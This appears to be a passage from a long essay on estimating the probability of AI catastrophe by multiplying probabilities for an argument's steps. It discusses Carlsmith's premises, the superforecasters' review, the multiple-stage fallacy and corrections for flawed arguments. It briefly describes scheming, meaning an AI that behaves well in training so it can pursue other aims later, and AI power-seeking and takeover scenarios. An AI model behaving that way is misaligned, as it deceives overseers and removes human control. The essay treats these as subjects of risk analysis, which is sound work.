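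Swoboda and colleagues made the distraction argument depend on all four of its effects, although a critic might need only one. They reduced this problem by testing each effect separately. They also say they weren't trying to capture exactly what any particular critic thinks, so critics can reply that they never made this argument.

Turner describes a dispute of this kind over an argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any goal, while a well-behaved system needs fairly specific ones, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that there are also vastly more ways for a neural network to memorise its training examples and fail on new ones than to learn the underlying rule, yet trained networks often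 learn the rule.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had made a similar argument, agreed that counting possible behaviours this way is invalid. But he said his own argument had always counted something else, such as the possible settings of the network's internal numbers. Turner didn't believe this, partly because Hubinger agreed that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them effectively. The critics might have avoided this part of the dispute by first sending Hubinger a numbered version of his argument and asking whether it was what he meant.

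## Putting a probability on each step

Once an argument is a numbered list, a reader can write a probability beside each premise and multiply. The rule for doing this is the chain rule of probability, which for three claims is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

"Given" means "on the assumption that", and probabilities of this kind are called conditional probabilities. Suppose a job applicant has a 30% chance of an interview, a 40% chance of an offer if she gets the interview, and a 90% chance of accepting if she gets the offer. The chance that she takes the job is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 11%. Before she hears about the interview, her chance of an offer is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. Someone who used that 12% instead of the 40% would count the chance of an interview twice and get about 3%.

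### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises multiply to about 5%. His 40% for the third premise reflects his hopes that fifty years is a long time to work on the problem, that ordinary testing should reveal many failures, and that only some kinds of system would have reason to hide their aims. For the fifth premise, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control.

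He was unsure of these numbers. With low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. A reader in 2026 who thinks the first two premises are now settled would get 10% from his original figures for the other four.

The most careful check on these numbers came from superforecasters, people selected for their accurate record on short-run questions. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021, later updated) reports that Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for the review, and that 21 superforecasters took part. They first made forecasts alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. The table gives the median for each premise, with the running product in brackets.

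| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% (65%) | 80% (80%) |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% (52%) | 90% (72%) |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% (21%) | 58% (42%) |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% (14%) | 25% (10%) |
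| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% (5%) | 5% (0.5%) |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% (5%) | 40% (0.2%) |

The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but when they estimated the chance of all six premises together, their median was 1%. It's tempting to conclude that multiplying made their answer five times too low. But a product of medians need not equal the median product, even when nobody has made a mistake. Here are three invented forecasters who all multiply correctly:

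| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Beth | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Carl | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 8% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 1%, though the median forecaster thinks there is an 8% chance of both. The superforecasters' gap could have arisen in this way, or many of them could have given a higher answer when they thought about the whole scenario at once. To find out, we would need to compare each person's product with their own overall estimate. Even if the two differed, that wouldn't show which was more accurate.

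The split is more informative about where the two sides disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three premises together twice the probability Carlsmith did (42% against 21%), but they gave the last three about one-fiftieth of his (0.5% against 25%). The fifth premise alone accounts for a factor of eight. So the superforecasters mostly accepted that people would build dangerous systems and that making them safe would be hard, but they expected people to contain the damage. People who compared only the totals of 5% and 0.2% could miss this and argue about when the systems would arrive instead.

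The disagreement over the sixth premise is different because whether a world run by machines would be a catastrophe depends partly on one's values. Carlsmith didn't think a good record of forecasting elections or wars was much reason to defer to the superforecasters on that. Overall, he moved only a little towards their view, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the number of steps. The same superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, by 2070. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. This is compatible with the 1% estimate because it covers 130 more years and uses different definitions, but quoting only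 one figure would mislead readers about how worried the group was.

Carlsmith's other reviewers, mostly philosophers and AI researchers, disagreed far more. Thorstad's overall probability was 0.00002%, or one in five million, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI, gave more than 77%. Most of Thorstad's optimism came from two numbers, 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth. With Carlsmith's 40% for both, Thorstad's total would have been about 0.7%, which is 32,000 times higher. A product of six numbers is only as reliable as the most extreme of them, so these two need much better support than the other four.

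### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. By Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the odds on prediction markets implied about 75%.

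Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this forecast as an example of how multiplying many stages can make almost anything look improbable. He thinks Silver estimated the last stages while picturing Trump as he was in August 2015, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won four times. People find it hard to revise their estimates enough for a situation they are only imagining. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can lower the overall probability by adding stages. A listed stage may also turn out to be unnecessary. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.

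This is one example, which Yudkowsky chose after seeing the result, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. He accepts that a low forecast might have been reasonable in 2015, but he objects to the 25%. Even that comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because traders in the March 2016 markets had seen how Trump passed the four stages, while the 25% assumed only that he had passed them.

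In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) worried that the format of Carlsmith's argument had mostly determined his answer of 5%. Soares argued that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's answer lies between the two. Soares's own estimates give the worry some support. He got 77% when he judged a three-step version of the argument and 69% when he quickly judged all six steps, although he was looking out for this effect and thought the true figure was higher than either.

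Carlsmith had also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only weak evidence in his favour, because he already knew the six-step answer and was trying to be consistent.

### When steps depend on each other

Poor conditioning can greatly change an argument's overall probability even when every number looks sensible. Suppose an argument has five steps, each 90% likely when judged by itself. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%.

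Now suppose that all five depend on one assumption, perhaps that AI systems will have long-term goals, which is 80% likely to be true. If it is true, each step is 98% likely, and if it is false, each is 58% likely. Apart from this assumption, the steps have nothing to do with each other. Each step is still 90% likely overall, because 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. But the chance of all five is much higher than before:

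0.8 × 0.98⁵ + 0.2 × 0.58⁵ ≈ 74%

The chain rule also gives 74%, as long as the reader raises the probability at each step. Each true step is evidence for the shared assumption, so the probabilities should be about 90%, 93%, 95%, 96% and 97%. A reader who assigns about 90% to every step will get 59%, even though each number looks reasonable.

An easier method is to make the assumption a premise. The reader then estimates only two probabilities, 80% for the assumption and about 90% for the rest of the argument if the assumption holds. Multiplying them gives 72%, and the cases where the assumption fails add about one percentage point. Carlsmith recommends something similar in his reply to Soares. If Trump's chances depend mainly on whether he is a good campaigner, the forecaster should estimate that directly.

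It isn't always obvious which way the dependence goes. Suppose AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. This suggests they are powerful and the precautions failed, which makes a complete takeover more likely. But it would also frighten people into acting. Carlsmith cites the strong public reaction to the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares cites Covid, which he thinks did far more damage without persuading governments to ban risky research on viruses. He also thinks few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so the warning might never come. Carlsmith had some sympathy with that last point and was considering a higher probability for his fifth premise.

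### Replies to the charge

The chain rule holds for any claims, however they depend on each other, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities can't give a wrong answer. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" makes this easy to forget. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name doesn't distinguish accusing someone of one of the listed mistakes from accusing them of using stages at all.

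Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that every one of his probabilities was conditional on the earlier steps, as he had said in a footnote. He also said he hadn't been looking for a low answer, since he would have signed up if the total had been high enough. But he admitted that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and then judge the next step as if they had really happened. His first attempt also had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

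Another commenter explained what full conditioning would have involved. Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and stay frozen. If that happened, it would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a big and successful industry. That would make it more likely that someone would eventually develop the technology for revival, and it would change most of the later probabilities too. Hardly anyone could carry all of those changes through about 30 steps.

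Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments do need many things to go a certain way. A prediction that someone will win the lottery, then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, deserves a very low probability, and the fallacy is no reason to refuse to multiply the probabilities. The skill is in finding the separate uncertainties an argument really has. Carlsmith thought the case for catastrophe has at least three: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail at it. He had also warned in his report that using very few premises can hide how many things must be true, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another better.

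Soares also objected to making catastrophe, rather than survival, depend on a chain of conditions. In Carlsmith's format, catastrophe needs six things to be true, and humanity survives if any one of them is false. Soares sketched the opposite argument, in which survival needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival, so the same method now makes catastrophe look likely. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but denied that survival strictly needs all three, because a careless research community might still solve an easy problem. That reply is right, and Soares had just made the same objection to Carlsmith's argument, that some of its stages are unnecessary.

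The forecaster Eli Lifland, another of the reviewers, proposed thinking about "win conditions", as players of strategy board games do. Carlsmith's premises lead people to imagine one system or group of systems and ask whether it takes over. Lifland would ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that takes over. This question draws more attention to the number of developers. If 20 developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one did would be 88%, so a probability that looks too high for one company could be too low for all of them together.

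Carlsmith replied that asking how to reach a good future brings in too many other issues, including the misuse of obedient systems and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that those were outside the report's scope, but thought it would still help to know which situations are stable enough to prevent the obvious catastrophes. Lifland got 30% using Carlsmith's six steps, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35–40%. So most of his disagreement with Carlsmith appears in his estimates for the original six steps, even without the new framing.

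### The Bentham's Bulldog dispute

The argument about stages started again after Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He called even that figure insane, in the sense that nobody should accept such a risk. The alignment researcher Max Harms, who works at MIRI, wrote a long rebuttal and checked this version of the stages with him:

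| What could prevent catastrophe, if the earlier things haven't | Chance it does | Chance it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better methods and developers use them | 70% | 30% |
| People catch AI doing something frightening and ban it | 60% | 40% |
| Even advanced AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

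The probabilities in the last column multiply to 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, since each number is conditional on the earlier protections having failed. He thought Silver's case was different, because once Trump had passed the first few stages, he was obviously likely to pass the rest. In the AI case, he argued, better methods would have a reasonable chance of working even if ordinary training failed.

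Harms replied that telling oneself a number is conditional doesn't make it conditional. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his uncertainty by taking "the outside view on each step", and Harms thought this was how people go wrong. To show why, Harms split the next hundred years into single years and gave humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, which implies a 63% chance that it kills everyone within the century. An optimist would reject that calculation at once, and so should be equally suspicious of five roughly chosen numbers that multiply to a small risk.

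The third line of the table is probably the weakest. If ordinary training has failed, one likely reason is that alignment is hard, which would make the better methods less likely to work too. Lowering the 70% in that line to 40% would double the total to 5.2%. Judging whether 40% is the right number requires an argument about why the training would have failed, not just a general charge of fallacy.

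The two also seem to have read the second line differently. Bentham's Bulldog wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the training scores come from people's ratings. Harms doubted that anyone would use this to build a superintelligence. After another writer suggested that Bentham's Bulldog meant today's alignment methods in general, Harms conceded that much of that criticism might fail. If the broader reading is right, the third line covers fewer methods than it appears to, and its 70% looks even more generous.

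Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. Someone could use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon, one rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were safe, or people could gradually hand over so much that they no longer controlled anything. Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse an 8% chance, about three times his figure for the whole chain. The 2.6% covered only that chain and was not his estimate of the danger from AI, although other people would probably quote it as if it were.

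### Does splitting a question make the answer more accurate?

Researchers have tested decomposition, splitting a question into parts and recombining the answers, on quantities they could look up. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected that multiplying estimates of the parts would help only when the quantity was extreme, such as a number in the millions, and people were very unsure of it. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition helped on nine problems of that kind, but was no more accurate than a direct guess on six problems about less extreme and less uncertain quantities. They then ran new experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems, and decomposition again helped with the extreme and uncertain quantities.

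It's hard to say which group the probability of an AI catastrophe belongs to. It is uncertain, but decomposition presumably helps with huge numbers because people know something about the parts. Someone with no idea how many litres of milk a country drinks in a year can estimate its population and how much each person drinks, then multiply. But Carlsmith's fifth premise is that power-seeking will grow until it disempowers nearly everyone, given four other things that haven't happened. That is not much easier to judge than the original question.

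The review chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors in the parts. Suppose each of a reader's six probabilities is 10% above or below its correct value. If three are too high and three too low, the errors nearly cancel and the product is only 3% off. If all six are too low, the product is little more than half what it should be. A reader who is generally pessimistic or optimistic about AI is likely to shift all six in the same direction.

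People who forecast for a living do use the method. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that the project's top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. Kaufman gives the example of a business that predicts its sales from the share of customers who get past each step toward a purchase. He thinks such estimates work far better than guessing the final rate directly. Both examples are encouraging, but forecasters and businesses like these see how their forecasts turn out and can correct the steps they keep getting wrong. No experiment has tested whether splitting a forecast into steps makes long-range forecasts about advanced AI more accurate.

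### Checks on a chain of probabilities

The simplest check is to write down a direct estimate of the conclusion's probability before multiplying the step probabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and AI researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave six probabilities that multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy himself, so he may have trusted the direct figure more. Someone who finds a gap like this can then work out which step's probability they would change to close it. If they aren't willing to change any, their direct estimate may rest on a feeling about the conclusion, or on a route to it that the listed steps omit.

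Carlsmith reversed the framing of his argument by restating all his premises in a hopeful form, such as "there won't be strong incentives to build such systems", and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. As Soares pointed out, this is the same calculation with each premise negated. It might help someone who feels that low numbers sound more sensible, but it can't reveal a problem with the list of premises. A better test is to write a new chain for the opposite conclusion, as Soares did for survival, and fill in the numbers without looking at the old ones. If one chain gives a 22.5% chance of survival and the other gives 95%, at least one of them has a bad number or an unnecessary step.

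It also helps to merge neighbouring steps and judge the result afresh. The superforecasters' medians for the fourth and fifth premises, 25% and 5%, combine to 1.25%. A reader who agrees with both should also agree that, if people have strong reasons to build these systems and safe ones are much harder to build, there is only a 1 in 80 chance that the systems permanently disempower humanity. Some readers will find that about right, but others will find it absurdly low even though they had accepted both 25% and 5%. Splitting a step can reveal just as much. Someone who gives 70% to "researchers find better methods and developers use them" could estimate the two halves separately, and might realise that they had thought only about the research.

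The last check is to add the missing routes. As the short guide *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out, a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together, or if a third holds alone. The full probability is therefore:

P(catastrophe) = P(the chain holds) + P(the chain fails) × P(catastrophe given that it fails)

Carlsmith says that his 5% is a lower bound for this reason, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit his premises. That is a modest correction to 5%, but a similar one could matter much more to a smaller estimate. If someone's chain comes to 0.2%, a 1% chance of catastrophe by some other route would make the total about six times as large, and refining the six original numbers would hardly change it.

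## Allowing for errors nobody has found

A careful reader can number the premises, check the probabilities and still miss an error. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) proposes a way to allow for missed errors in the final estimate.

They point out that when an expert calculates the risk of a catastrophe, the result is only the risk if the calculation is right. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

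P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The expert supplies P(X given A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader has to estimate the probability that the argument is flawed and the probability of a catastrophe if it is. The second estimate is roughly what the reader would believe without the argument. Most arguments contain small mistakes, so an argument should count as flawed only if a mistake makes the expert's figure useless.

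In Ord and colleagues' example, the reported risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

### Mistakes in careful work

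To show that a one in a thousand chance of a flaw isn't far-fetched, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields.

| Kind of work | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.006% |
| The same, if all journals got the scrutiny top ones get | 0.1% to 1% (estimate) |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% |
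| Spreadsheets in real use | About 88% |

These rates measure different things. Many spreadsheet errors are presumably harmless, while journals retract only papers with serious and visible faults, so retraction rates understate how many papers contain errors. None of the figures covers long essays about the future, which probably have a higher error rate than papers in *Nature*.

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was adding heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation mistake, because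 one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Arguments about AI contain little calculation, so their worst mistakes are likely to be in the theory or the model, such as describing a system by its "goals" when some other description would predict its behaviour better.

The closest parallel to an argument about AI risk comes from physics. Some people feared that particle colliders might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of it. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the analysis would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

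The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument, which relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would observe that survival even if such collisions destroyed most planets. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and got a risk below one in a trillion per year. The experts had relied on a flawed argument, but its conclusion was, if anything, too cautious.

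### The correction in both directions

Suppose someone argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total is:

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05%

That is about 500,000 times the argument's own figure. Now suppose someone else argues that catastrophe is 95% likely, and the reader sees a 30% chance of a flaw and the same 5% risk if there is one:

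0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%

Allowing for error raises the first estimate and lowers the second, because it pulls both towards 5%. It has much less effect on estimates that are already moderate. Thorstad's six probabilities for Carlsmith's premises multiply to one in five million. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is badly wrong, and the estimate in that case is 1%, the total rises to about 0.1%, which is 5,000 times higher. The same correction lowers Carlsmith's 5% only to 4.6%.

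The next table varies the fallback.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | One-in-a-billion argument, 1% chance of a flaw | 95% argument, 30% chance of a flaw | 95% argument, 70% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 66.5% | 28.6% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 68% | 32% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 81.5% | 63.5% |

For the reassuring argument, the answer is almost exactly proportional to the fallback, and the expert's estimate of one in a billion hardly matters. The fallback matters a lot for the alarming argument only if the reader distrusts that argument.

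One way to estimate the chance of a hidden flaw is to count the steps the conclusion depends on. If each of ten steps has a 3.5% chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 30%. Another way is to look at how often critics have found serious faults in similar arguments. The probabilities assigned earlier may already include some of this doubt. Someone who gave a premise 60% partly because the reasoning for it seemed shaky shouldn't discount it again for the same reason.

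It is harder to decide what probability to fall back on if the argument is wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses this in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). In his example, an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and you know nothing else about the election. The chance that the model has a bug is far higher than one in a billion. Alexander argues that without the model you would have said 50%, so any reason to distrust it should move you back towards 50%, even if a bug could equally have made the number too low. By contrast, if you hold one of a billion lottery tickets, one in a billion is a sensible estimate of your chance of winning even if you have misunderstood how the lottery works, because you have no reason to think it favours your ticket.

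An AI catastrophe isn't obviously like either case. It has no natural starting probability such as 50%, and the estimate depends on which past cases someone compares it to. The fallback probability should also reflect other arguments, so if a reader rejects one account of an AI takeover but still worries about misuse, their fallback for catastrophe from any cause should include the risk of misuse. It shouldn't come from the estimates of experts whom the rejected account convinced.

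Ord and colleagues met this difficulty with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the safety report was one in 10,000, then the chance of catastrophe given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They could find no good argument that it was, and concluded that the report shouldn't be the final word. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, meanwhile, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The LHC has since run without causing a catastrophe, but that was the likely outcome on either view.

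One worry about the formula is that it could rule out every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems equally likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel. Their own argument might also be flawed, but even a reader who thinks it 90% likely that they are wrong would raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

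### Distrusting an argument without finding a fault

The formula treats doubt as a number to put on one argument at a time. Other writers defend broader habits of distrust.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013, Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped trusting these reactions after reading other cranks, who were just as persuasive about theories that couldn't all be true. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to accept what the professors said. Finding an argument convincing is not evidence that it is true if false arguments convince you as often as true ones.

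Most readers are somewhere between that and perfect judgment. Suppose 5% of the surprising arguments a reader meets are right, and the reader is convinced by 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A convincing argument then has only a 7% chance of being right. If careful checking cuts the 60% to 10%, the chance rises to 32%. So the sensible amount of helplessness depends on how well a person can check arguments in a given field. Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most areas.

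Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a related problem in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking combines every consideration in a single chain of reasoning and accepts the conclusion. Cluster thinking looks at a decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits how much an unreliable one can affect the decision.

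Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards colonising space. In his example, a sequence thinker multiplies the tiny chance that the research matters by an enormous number of future lives, then cuts the result by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% for various doubts. The cuts reduce it by a factor of 8,000 in all, and the space charity still comes out ahead. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one weak point in the space charity's favour, and would give it no more weight if the number of future lives were a thousand times larger.

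Karnofsky's main complaint is that a single missing or badly judged step can ruin a chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson defended cryonics with ten propositions, each of which he considered 50% to 80% likely. If the true probability of one was one in 100,000, or if he left out a condition that unlikely, his overall estimate would be far too high. A cluster thinker might therefore find no fault in an argument for AI catastrophe and still give it little weight. Changing that person's mind would require making the argument less uncertain, for instance with experiments, not just answering objections.

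Cluster thinking has its own weaknesses. It is meant to produce decisions, so someone can use it without settling on a probability. The perspectives may share an error, for example if the experts all learned the subject from the same book. One of the perspectives can be "what seems normal is probably right", which counts against every warning about something new. GiveWell uses both styles, and Karnofsky thinks sequence thinking is better for discussion and for discovering important new ideas.

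A third reason for distrust is that readers may hear a one-sided set of arguments. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, observes that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into opposing arguments. People who find the idea silly usually work on something else. The best case for their view may therefore never get written, which would make the case for danger look stronger than it is.

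Persuasion also filters the audience. Suppose an argument has five steps, each of which convinces 70% of the people who hear it, and the rest leave. Only 24% of the original audience hear the fifth step, and 70% of those accept it. So most people who have heard the whole argument believe it, though only 17% of the original audience do. The sceptics also look confused, because each of them rejected a step that convinced most of the people who heard it.

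This is a good reason not to rely on how many specialists agree, but it is little evidence about whether the conclusion is true. Biologists, for example, have far better prepared answers than creationists do, and the biologists are right. The imbalance has also shifted since 2023, because AI companies now employ people to write arguments that their systems are safe. Sempere put the chance of doom at around 10%, and suggested asking whether a model of the risk is roughly correct and what the risk would be if it isn't, which restates Ord and colleagues' formula.

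### How far to take the distrust

Despite these doubts, a long argument can be a good one. It may be long because its readers are new to the subject, or because it offers several reasons for one premise, which makes the case for that premise stronger. Logan Zoellner comes close to rejecting long arguments as a rule in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, which criticizes long lists of claims. In the discussion that followed, Zoellner said that a strong argument should fit into a sentence or two.

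The physicists' work on colliders includes long arguments of both kinds. The Brookhaven analysis was a chain, in which one bad step could spoil the result. Mangano and a colleague later wrote an equally careful paper about black holes at the LHC, but gave it three layers of argument. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge. Black holes made by cosmic rays would then be just as dangerous as the LHC's, and the Earth has survived those. If that argument failed too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. If each layer had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 8,000.

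Shortening an argument doesn't remove its premises. "We can always switch it off" is six words long, but it is true only if people notice the problem in time, agree on what to do and still have access to the switch.

Doubt about an argument for catastrophe also doesn't show that AI is safe. Harms points out that the story in which humans stay in power has many assumptions too, and that nobody should be sure they have listed all the ways it could fail. In the worked example, a 30% chance of a flaw lowered the estimated probability of catastrophe from 95% to 68%, which would hardly change what a government ought to do. Sempere suggests that unknown factors should move very high estimates towards 50%. That seems right for Alexander's election, but for AI the estimate should move towards the reader's fallback estimate, which could be much lower than 50% or somewhat higher.

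In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) complains that when other philosophers confidently dismiss the risk, he often can't tell whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable, and holds that uncertainty about something this serious calls for caution and research. This is a persuasive case against ignoring the subject, but it doesn't settle how much caution is worth its downsides. To decide that, people still need at least a rough estimate of the risk.

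A blanket rule against trusting long arguments would also reject true conclusions. Alexander accepts that learned helplessness, the habit of not acting on arguments merely because they seem convincing, has the same drawback. He says the few people who never acquire it become terrorists or believe in quack medicine more often, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. Under the rule, AI companies could not reassure anyone, because a serious safety case is long too. Length is also no reason to doubt a mathematical proof if a computer has checked every line.

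### Reporting a range of belief and plausibility

Someone who allows for hidden errors has to decide which probability to report. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends separating the probability based on one's own reading of the evidence, perhaps 80% "by my lights", from the probability after allowing for the views of equally capable people who disagree, perhaps 60%. The first is usually more useful to publish, because readers who combine many people's figures won't count the same opinions twice.

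Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would separate the evidence from the ignorance. Picture a die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are hidden. Lohn distinguishes three questions about the next roll:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? One side in six certainly has one, so the *belief* is 1/6.
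- How far is a star still possible? Four sides could have one, so the *plausibility* is 4/6.
- How probable is a star? If the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the answer is 1/3.

For AI, an expert would split 100% into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N). A policymaker who hears an expert report a 25% risk would also want to know I, because the 25% could come from C = 25%, N = 75% and I = 0%, or from C = 0.1%, N = 0.3% and I = 99.6%.

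Lohn applies this to a study in which a worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group, which tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, put it at 0.1%. In principle, both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they saw against it and how much they thought they didn't know. Nobody asked them about this, so it is only a possibility, and Lohn thinks their actual reasons suggest that their beliefs differ.

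The difference between ignorance and disbelief matters even more when someone combines experts' judgments. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, on independent evidence. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 32%. If both are certain that the rest counts against catastrophe, the standard method gives 4.2%. In that second case, another method gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that having several methods with varied and sometimes paradoxical results is a serious shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at judging belief than at judging probability.

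Lohn's formula for probability also depends on a hidden assumption that the unknown evidence would look like the tiny amount already known. In the case with 99.6% ignorance, the formula gives 25%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety would give about 50%.

The ranges are most useful when a reader doesn't want to choose a fallback, the probability to use if the argument is flawed. Lohn discounts an unreliable expert by assigning part of the total to ignorance, and a reader can do the same with an argument that may be flawed. The 95% argument with a 30% chance of a flaw then has a belief of 66.5% and a plausibility of 96.5%, which are the overall probabilities with fallbacks of 0% and 100%. The range for the one-in-a-billion argument with a 1% chance of a flaw is from practically zero to just over 1%.

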